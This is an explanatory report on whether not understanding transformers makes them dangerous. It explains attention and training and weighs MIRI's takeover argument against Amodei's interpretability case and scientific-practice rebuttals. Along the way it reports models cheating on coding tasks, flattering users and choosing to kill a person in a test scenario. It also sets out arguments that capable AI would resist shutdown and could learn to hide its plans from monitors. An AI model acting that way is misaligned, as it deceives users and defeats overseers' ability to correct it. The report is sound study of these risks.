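# Are transformers dangerous because nobody fully understands how they work?

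## What a transformer is, and what about it is not understood

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which was developed at Google for machine translation. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use modified versions of it. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the method for adjusting its numbers, but an automatic process called training produces the rules by which the finished model translates a sentence or repairs code. The people who run the training cannot fully explain how the resulting model works.

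Some researchers and company leaders consider that gap dangerous. They argue that further trial and error with such systems might produce something far more capable than its makers, with aims they did not foresee, and that nobody could predict this by examining the systems' internals. Critics reply that scientists and engineers have often used things before they could explain them, and that not understanding a machine is no basis for predicting what it will become. The phrase "nobody understands how they work" covers several different claims, at least one of which is plainly false.

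### From text to a prediction

Before a transformer processes any text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed list. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has a list of 250,624 tokens. A table assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered row of numbers, 6,144 of them in this model. These numbers are some of the model's weights, which are set by training rather than by hand and determine what the network computes. This model has about 379 billion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, the largest model with published weights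 at its release in July 2026.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 61 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can depend on the vector at "dog" ten words earlier. A feed-forward part then works on each position alone, multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, applying a simple fixed function (in the 2017 version, replacing every negative number with zero) and multiplying by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. Recent models reduce the computation in the feed-forward part. Most layers of the K2-Horizon model hold 192 alternative feed-forward networks, and a small trained selector picks 8 of them for each token, so only about 24 billion weights take part in any one step.

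After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score for every token on the list, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities, which add up to 1, are the prediction of the next token. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the whole computation.

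### Attention, worked by hand

Attention is the distinctive part of the design, and it fits on one line. For each position, the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices of weights to get three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues reads:

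Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive shares that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then produces an average of the values for each position, weighted by those shares. If the d entries in each query and key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, softmax would receive scores so large that training could barely adjust the weights.

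If d = 2, the query is (1, 0), and the two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the dot products are 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.71 and 0. Since e to the power 0.71 is about 2.03 and e to the power 0 is 1, the total is 3.03 and the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. If the values at the two positions are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (6.7, 3.3). Engineers call these shares "attention weights", but the network computes them afresh for every text, unlike the weights that training sets.

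A reader who has followed this knows every number in the calculation but not what the calculation is for. The share of 0.67 might help link a pronoun to its noun, match a closing bracket to an opening one, or do nothing useful. That depends on what (1, 0) represents in this network and what later layers do with (6.7, 3.3), and no engineer assigned a meaning to either vector. The largest K2-Horizon model runs 48 such calculations side by side in each of its 61 layers, 2,928 in all, on vectors of 128 numbers instead of two.

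The inventors were in the same position with the first transformers. Vaswani and colleagues specified eight parallel attention calculations, or "heads", per layer. They did not specify that any head should deal with grammar, but when they inspected the heads after training, they reported that many appeared to behave in ways related to sentence structure. Newer designs have altered the attention formula (69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use a variant that needs less computation), but their engineers can write down the variants just as exactly.

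### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, which produce gibberish. The program feeds in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a formula measures the error, or loss. For language models, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

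Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it:

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇L(θ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here θ is the full list of weights, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with a gradient of 2 falls by 0.002. Working systems use refinements of this rule. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models in this way on 33 trillion tokens. The rule has no term for grammar, arithmetic or truth, so if the network learns to handle any of these, it does so because handling them lowered the loss.

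At this stage, a network continues text. To make it answer questions and carry out tasks, developers train it further, first on examples of good responses and later by reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an Allen Institute for AI model with 32 billion weights. Next-token training took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine days.

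In next-token training, the text supplies the right answer at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model attempts a whole task and a checking program scores the outcome. The attempt may include web searches or running code. Training then adjusts the weights to make choices like those in successful attempts more probable. The K2-Horizon team did this in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. When the program scores only the outcome, training strengthens whatever procedure passed the check, which may not be the one the developers intended.

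### What researchers know, and how completely

A transformer's design and arithmetic are completely known. Simon and colleagues add that nothing about the training process "is hidden", because the update rule is explicit and a researcher can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity and not opacity, by which they mean concealment. Most writers on the dangers of AI use "opacity", as this report does from here on, to mean that anyone can read every weight but nobody understands the procedure the weights carry out.

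It is harder to explain why training finds weights that also work on new inputs, and the explanation so far is partial. Classical learning theory gives guarantees for simple models. Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, and Simon and colleagues write that these networks learn and generalise better than the classical theory can guarantee or explain. They also acknowledge that current training methods came largely from trial and error, which carries some weight because they argue that a proper theory is on its way. The K2-Horizon report gives two examples of such trial and error. A recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics failed on the smallest model, whose outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. For two somewhat larger models, the team found that training for coding went better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics.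 These discoveries are useful, but nobody derived them from a theory. Some regularities do hold, including the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a network's average error to its size, data and computing power.

The largest gap is in understanding what procedure a trained model's weights carry out. Suppose a model correctly answers that 36 plus 59 is 95. It may have memorised the sum, added the digits and carried the one, or combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact rule for the last digit. All three methods give the same answer here but could give different answers on longer numbers. The weights determine which method the model uses, but they are a list of billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity, has recovered only fragments of such procedures. *The Past and Future of AI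 Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a task because they did not design the method.

Saying that a transformer only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next token, does not identify the mechanism that produces its output. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the argument that such descriptions leave no mystery about how the model works. The same network also multiplies matrices before training, when its weights are random and its output is noise, so matrix multiplication alone cannot explain why the trained network can add.

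Testing has revealed a lot about what models do, but testers can never try every possible input. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that laboratories test a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching. A list of 250,624 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ different sequences of just ten tokens, and a tester who ran a billion of them every second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but there are also far too many sensible prompts of ordinary length to run. Testers therefore run a sample and infer how the model would respond to the rest. They can miss jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into giving answers its makers trained it to refuse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to find it by trying.

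### Ordinary software and the two kinds of black box

Amodei contrasts this with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Even in a large program, which can surprise its owners and which few people could explain in full, somebody wrote each line for a purpose. When the tip comes out wrong, an engineer can look for the line responsible and change it. A trained network has no such line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" a model's behaviour more than designing it.

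Developers can often change a model's behaviour without locating its cause in the weights. For example, the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to fall into repetitive loops, and the team treated the fault with a short extra round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, drawn from the models' own loops. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. But developers who treat a fault this way lack the assurance that comes with correcting a line of code, because they know the fault has become rarer in their tests but not what else the extra training altered.

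"Black box" can also mean a system whose owner keeps it secret, which has little to do with opacity. A bank may hide its credit-scoring program from customers while the programmers who wrote it understand it well. Secrecy about AI models comes in degrees. Many companies offer only access to the running system. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models. Ettinger and colleagues also released the training data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, and argue that others can now trace a model's chains of reasoning back to the text it learned from. *K2-Horizon* came with 380 saved versions and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Outsiders can therefore inspect everything its makers had, but they will not find an explanation of how the model adds two numbers. Publication ends secrecy and gives researchers better material for studying opacity, but they still have to work out how the model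 works.

Some researchers dispute that there is much left to explain. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that talk of black boxes is mystification that helps to sell AI. They say that people designed and built these networks, and know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They add that experts understand pendulums and databases, even though these also behave in ways nobody can predict or control. They are right that people can understand a system without being able to predict it. But even a complete account of a network's design and purpose doesn't show whether a model that adds numbers memorised the answers or learned to carry. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding, and settling it would not show whether what remains unexplained matters for safety.

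Some people argue that it is dangerous in itself to keep training more capable systems when nobody can read the procedure inside them, because nobody can rule out harmful behavior. Others argue that such gaps in understanding are ordinary in science and engineering, and that not knowing how a machine works is no evidence that it will cause harm.

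## The case that not understanding these systems makes them dangerous

*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), written for the research project AI Impacts, gives the shortest written version of the argument, in four premises. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The first premise is that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the mechanisms it relies on. The second is that AI developers instead train a random system toward the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using. The third is that systems nobody understands are more likely to have consequences nobody wanted, and the fourth is that if such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

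The argument describes training accurately, so its strength depends mostly on whether systems nobody understands go wrong more often. The best reason to believe they do is that people who don't understand a system have trouble ruling out misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted, with some confidence, how changing one would change the program's behaviour. People who know that much can search for the conditions under which a program would misbehave. Developers of a language model can rely only on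 the cases they have tried, and Amodei concludes that they therefore struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss OceanGate, a company that measured the strain in the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible. The readings changed, but nobody had a good enough theory of such hulls to know which readings meant danger. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The case shows how monitoring can fail without a theory behind it. It does not show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose a case that ended badly. A fair test would also count the poorly understood machines that gave no trouble.

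In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Grok, a chatbot that began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. They say its builders may have caused this by accident while pushing the model in some other direction, but they don't rule out that the builders did it on purpose.

Grace and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. First, drug development and some other fields seem to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanism, which counts against the historical premise. Second, the argument gives a reason to think AI is unusually risky but no reason to think the harm could reach humanity as a whole. That is a large gap in an argument about extinction, and it may explain why few people defend the argument on its own. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists people who have discussed eight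 of the ten arguments favourably, but lists no one for the black-box argument. Writers who fear opaque AI mostly rely on longer arguments.

### From an unwanted result to a system nobody can stop

Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to have an unexplained side effect. Anyone making the longer argument has to explain why people could not do the same with an AI system. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a full explanation, starting with capability.

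MIRI's researchers don't think AI capability is capped at the human level. They note that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They also expect companies to keep making AI more capable without understanding the systems they build. Yudkowsky and Soares give the small example of SwiGLU, a component now common in transformers, which its inventor found by a kind of blind testing. The paper that introduced it offers no explanation of why it works beyond a joke: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

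A system would need more than capability to be hard to stop. MIRI adds that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks must behave in a goal-directed way, which means that it keeps steering toward a particular outcome when something gets in its way. It need not have desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game, changing its tactics in response to its opponent's moves while continuing to play for a win.

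During training, however, developers can score only what a system does. MIRI argues that they have no method for giving it a particular aim or for confirming that it has that aim. As Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, "You don't get what you train for." Suppose a company trains a system to handle customer complaints and scores it on how many it closes. The system might aim to satisfy customers or merely to close files, and the scores would look the same as long as both aims led to the same results. MIRI expects training to produce substitute aims like this, which stop matching the intended aim once the system gains new options, much as the human taste for sugar stopped tracking good nutrition when people invented junk food.

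An unintended aim could still be harmless. MIRI replies, in the version of *The problem* (2025) on the forum LessWrong, that most of the aims a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could have would be very bad for people. MIRI therefore considers it a fallacy to infer that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because nobody can predict in detail what such a system would do. This is the weakest part of MIRI's account, because it counts possible aims as though training picked among them at random, whereas training starts from human writing and then rewards behaviour that people like. That must narrow the range somewhat, but nobody can yet tell from the weights by how much.

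On MIRI's account, a system would then resist correction even without an instinct for survival. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off or changes that goal. Plans that prevent both therefore work better, as do plans that gain money, influence or computing power. Researchers call the tendency toward such plans instrumental convergence. Resistance to correction would also remove the usual safety margin of trial and error, which works only while people can survive the errors and try again. MIRI argues that many of the relevant problems will not show up in weaker systems, where a failure would do little harm.

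With these additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding the mechanisms it relies on.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it performs well, so nobody understands the mechanisms inside the result.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have consequences that nobody wanted.
4. Trial and error will keep raising the capability of AI systems, past that of the best humans, before anyone understands them.
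5. Training selects for performance and not for intended aims, so a highly capable system will probably pursue aims its makers did not intend.
6. The makers will not reliably detect and repair those aims before the system becomes powerful.
7. A highly capable system with such aims will resist correction and shutdown.
8. The harm may therefore be catastrophic, and people may get no second attempt.

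Because the last step uses the word "may", people can accept it with very different degrees of alarm. The argument from Grace and colleagues requires only a risk large enough to worry about, while MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. If the disaster requires steps 4 to 7 all to hold, and someone gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the overall chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To reach 90%, the four would have to average a little over 97%. Giving each step even odds produces about 6%, which is far below MIRI's figure but still far more risk than anyone would accept from an aircraft.

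### What its holders want done

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the race toward superintelligence. Their book came out in September 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* credits them with "new heights of unambivalence". They summarise the trouble with current methods as "grown, not crafted". They see value in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, and report that about a decade ago they told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way to. But they guess that the field has come somewhere between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the distance it needs to cover, a range wide enough to suggest that the guess is rough.

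Soares has separately argued that AI used to be a science but no longer is. When the systems barely worked, researchers were looking for a theory of thinking. They failed to find one, and the field discovered that it could get better results from larger networks and more data without needing to understand the resulting systems. He expects the fastest route to more capable systems to continue to reveal little about how they work. The theory of deep learning that Simon and colleagues expect might answer part of this complaint, but it would not necessarily explain what a particular network is doing.

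Soares also doubts that understanding would arrive in a safe order. A researcher who understands a network well enough to aim it at a chosen goal will also see its inefficiencies, and someone else can use that knowledge to build a stronger one. He guesses that the gains in capability would come before the ability to aim it. Even a good theory might then fail the first time people relied on it at full scale, just as Newton's mechanics is accurate enough to put a satellite in orbit but would misdirect a craft moving at close to the speed of light. He thinks regulators couldn't tell a real solution from a plausible one while the field has no agreed theory to judge by.

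Amodei agrees with much of this account of the problem but recommends nearly the opposite response. He calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", although a footnote to his essay lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. He thinks many of the risks that worry people result from opacity and would be much easier to address if developers could see inside the models. His clearest example is deception. He writes that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

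He also points out that opacity prevents developers from ruling out dangerous tendencies and prevents people who suspect such tendencies from catching a model acting on them. In April 2025, he thought there was not yet truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find some. He therefore wants to speed up interpretability research with more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China that might give the research an extra year or two. He does not propose stopping AI development, because he considers the technology's progress unstoppable.

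By his dates, powerful AI could arrive years before interpretability is ready for it, as he partly admits. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was more ambitious: to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If Soares is right about which gains come first, putting more people on interpretability would also shorten the time available. Neither man offers a measurement that would settle this.

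A more radical group thinks the race cannot be won, even in principle. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, argues this in the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He relies on a 2022 paper in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people cannot understand or predict even today's AI. Smarter systems will be even harder to understand, so Hunt concludes that AI will always stay ahead of its makers and that no safeguard will be guaranteed to work. He wants a global pause on the largest models while people debate what to do.

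Hunt does not give enough support for moving from "only probabilistic" to "useless", since every safeguard in engineering is probabilistic. He treats this case differently because he thinks a superintelligence would find and exploit any hole, however small. That assumes the system already has hostile aims and is free to look for holes. Yampolskiy does not go so far. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, while Hunt thought the change was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Both estimates double the chance, but neither man shows how he arrived at his starting number.

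### How much of the argument depends on opacity

People feared being overtaken by machines long before anybody trained a neural network. According to TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*, Samuel Butler wrote in a letter that year that humans were creating their own successors and would end up as their caretakers. A character in George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) has a similar worry and, according to the summary in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, foresees machines taking over even intellectual work. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads Eliot's chapter as an experiment in how a writer can imagine the future at all, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast. Still, one of Butler's examples was the watch, and watchmakers understand fully how watches work. If people had the same fear about machines they understood, perhaps opacity is only the latest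 reason for it.

An old fear can still be well founded, and later evidence can make it more reasonable. Someone could have thought such a disaster barely possible in 1990 and likely after learning how developers train their systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares's own history gives the objection some force. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* they recall that they began working on the problem before it was clear that gradient descent would dominate the field. They thought then that humanity had a decent chance of working out how intelligence works on the way to building it, and they still expected such a system to be difficult to aim.

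Steps 2 and 3 of the argument depend on opacity. If developers could read any network as Deep Blue's engineers could read their program, neither step would apply to AI. Step 1 would be unaffected because it is a claim about the past.

Capability can rise (step 4) without opacity, since people can also improve a machine they understand, and often faster. Unintended aims (step 5) come mainly from training systems by scoring their behaviour. A developer who fully understood a system but trained it on closed complaints could still get one that pursues closed complaints. Programmers who wrote the aim in by hand could also choose badly, which MIRI treats as a separate and equally unsolved problem. Resistance to shutdown (step 7) is supposed to follow from having almost any aim and being good at pursuing it, whether or not anyone understands how the system works.

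Opacity matters most in the remaining step, detection and repair (step 6). If developers could see a wrong aim early and knew how to change it, the argument would fail even if its other steps held. Amodei hopes they will be able to do this. MIRI's researchers think the prospects would still be "grim" with effective interpretability tools, because the same machinery would make a superintelligence both useful and dangerous, with no separate part for bad intentions that developers could remove. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a company whose tools raised an alarm would just retrain the model until the alarm stopped, which might teach the model to hide its plans without giving them up.

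Those objections are strongest against partial reading, which triggers an alarm in only some fraction of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if researchers had designed their systems precisely, from a mature theory of intelligence, they might be able to notice flaws and repair them. So even on their view a deep enough understanding would help a great deal, but they doubt that anyone will get it in time. Opacity therefore matters because it takes away the most obvious means of catching the feared behaviour early, even though it doesn't cause that behaviour.

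### Who finds it convincing

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which AI Impacts tested its arguments on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again. One of the eleven was a control that had the same introduction as the others, about a threat to humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

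In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3% for the real arguments. With 500 participants, that is roughly 100 people moving up and 75 down, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in fifteen if the arguments had no effect. The black-box argument was among the weakest at raising estimates, along with the arguments about large impacts and competition between many parties. An appeal to expert opinion was the weakest. Arguments about familiar human failings getting out of hand, such as people using AI to impose their own values or build dangerous tools, raised estimates the most.

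The music argument's results undermine most inferences one might draw from the poll. It was third worst at raising people's estimates but third best in their ratings of how compelling it was. In the first, smaller poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it (21 against 7, with 12 unmoved). The pollsters call the exercise "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. If they shared the arguments out evenly, only about 45 people in the main round read the one about black boxes. The black-box argument's poor showing is weak evidence even of how persuasive it is. It doesn't establish whether the argument is sound, because people can be unmoved by a correct argument and can find an argument for doom based on music production compelling.

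Experts also disagree about several of the numbered steps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, which is close to step 4. Those answers date from before February 2025, and Field warns that expert views on such questions change quickly. On step 7, 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, while 35% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. On the conclusion, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate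 those risks, so some must have held both views, which are compatible.

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who knew less of the safety literature leaned toward the tool view. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and familiarity with the term had a modest negative correlation (−0.30) with believing that people can always switch a system off. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having met the arguments. It is equally possible that people who are already worried seek out the arguments. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship.

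He ran a relevant test in which each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a real effect, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature. None of the nine statements mentioned opacity, so the survey cannot show how many of the worried experts are worried because nobody understands the systems.

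## The reply from scientific practice

The argument from opacity starts from the historical claim that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the mechanisms it relies on. Critics reply that engineers and doctors have often developed successful technologies and treatments before understanding how they worked. They also say that a prediction of catastrophe should be treated as science only if it could be proved wrong, and that trained networks are easier to experiment on than almost anything else scientists study. If they are right, not understanding transformers is a normal stage of research that researchers will get past in the usual way.

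### Use before explanation

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. More than a century passed before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work such an engine could get from heat, and Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid. By the time Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected him, around 1850, Britain already had thousands of miles of railway. Other cases follow the same order:

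| Technology | First use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Selective breeding | About 10,000 years ago | Mendel's laws of inheritance, which he published in 1866 and other biologists took up in 1900 |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, 1824 to 1851 |
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | Germ theory from the 1860s, viruses in the 1890s |
| Ether anaesthesia | 1846 | Still partial |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins |

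Scherer, in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (2017), uses Edward Jenner's vaccine to argue against banning opaque AI. The vaccine worked even though Jenner's contemporaries wrongly believed that bad-smelling fumes spread infectious disease. Doctors still prescribe tricyclic antidepressants for depression and nerve pain, although pharmacologists have hypotheses but no settled explanation for why they help. Patients can take such drugs with some confidence because regulators make companies test them first. Scherer wants more testing of AI for the same reason, though he thinks a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would be impractical for such complex software.

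These cases show that people can use a technology well before they understand it, but they don't show whether understanding usually comes first. Physicists had worked out the nuclear chain reaction on paper before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that in the traditional sciences, reliable technology typically comes out of theory. Neither he nor the critics have counted cases. A list of successes also leaves out harmful practices that people followed for ages without understanding them. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, and experience did not expose the mistake because sick people often recover or die whatever the doctor does.

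### The alchemy exchange

Machine-learning researchers argued about this themselves in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood.

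In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that in the history of technology the artefact has "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He likened complaints that deep learning lacks a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He argued that theory comes later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

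Some of LeCun's examples are weaker than others. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, several years before anyone built an electronic one. The telescope appeared in 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses form an image only three years later. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a full theory of lift, but they had spent part of 1901 measuring the lift of small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

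Measurements of that sort are close to what Rahimi wanted. Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. One of their puzzles was that an optimiser that lowers a network's error on its training data faster can leave the network worse on new data. They think this happens because engineers adjust their designs until the usual training methods work on them, and those designs often fail with other methods. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods matter because they speed up work and fix immediate problems, but he said the field lacked small experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from.

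The two men therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests, and neither of them was discussing danger to the public. LeCun worried about repeating an earlier mistake. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it did. That is a good argument against waiting for a theory before using a method, but it doesn't help in judging how much harm the method might do in the meantime.

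Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, later told VentureBeat that LeCun's comparison fails because earlier engineers built on natural science and so understood the underlying mechanisms. Historically, this is about half right. In Newcomen's engine, condensing steam left a partial vacuum and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Scientists had known about atmospheric pressure since the 1640s, but they still knew nothing of thermodynamics. Gilbert is more persuasive about dams. An engineer can plan a dam much larger than any existing one because the theory of moving water applies at every size, whereas he thinks developers have made language models bigger than anyone knows how to investigate scientifically. By then, "alchemy" was also no longer only an insult. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had himself compared training to alchemy in May 2023 and added that his company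 had built only the process that builds the model.

### Predictions that nothing could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. If no possible observation would count against a theory, the observations that fit it give little reason to believe it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing this test. The three have a stake in the answer. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

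Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, so that people can check it. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares do list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say are just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. The list includes a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and several models that chose to kill a person in a scenario Anthropic had constructed. Barnett and colleagues answer that people cheat, flatter and kill too, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They also point out that millions of people use these systems every day and, as of November 2025, had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone.

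Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, and she might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that she is without specific evidence.

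The example is right about who needs to provide evidence. But people trust the coworker because they have known many coworkers, and nobody has comparable experience with systems far more capable than people. The coworker also was not produced by thousands of rounds of training that rewarded her for looking generous. The "human drives" theory also has the fault that Barnett and colleagues criticize. It's hard to think of a misbehaviour that would refute the theory, because people have done nearly every bad thing that a chatbot could describe or attempt.

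S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which S.K. considers an alien drive that people struggle to explain. S.K. also thinks the absence of murderous plots shows little, because no known model could yet survive without people and none would gain anything by destroying them. This is reasonable, but it means the charge is partly right. If weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, their good behaviour can't count against it, and the theory has not yet faced a test it could fail.

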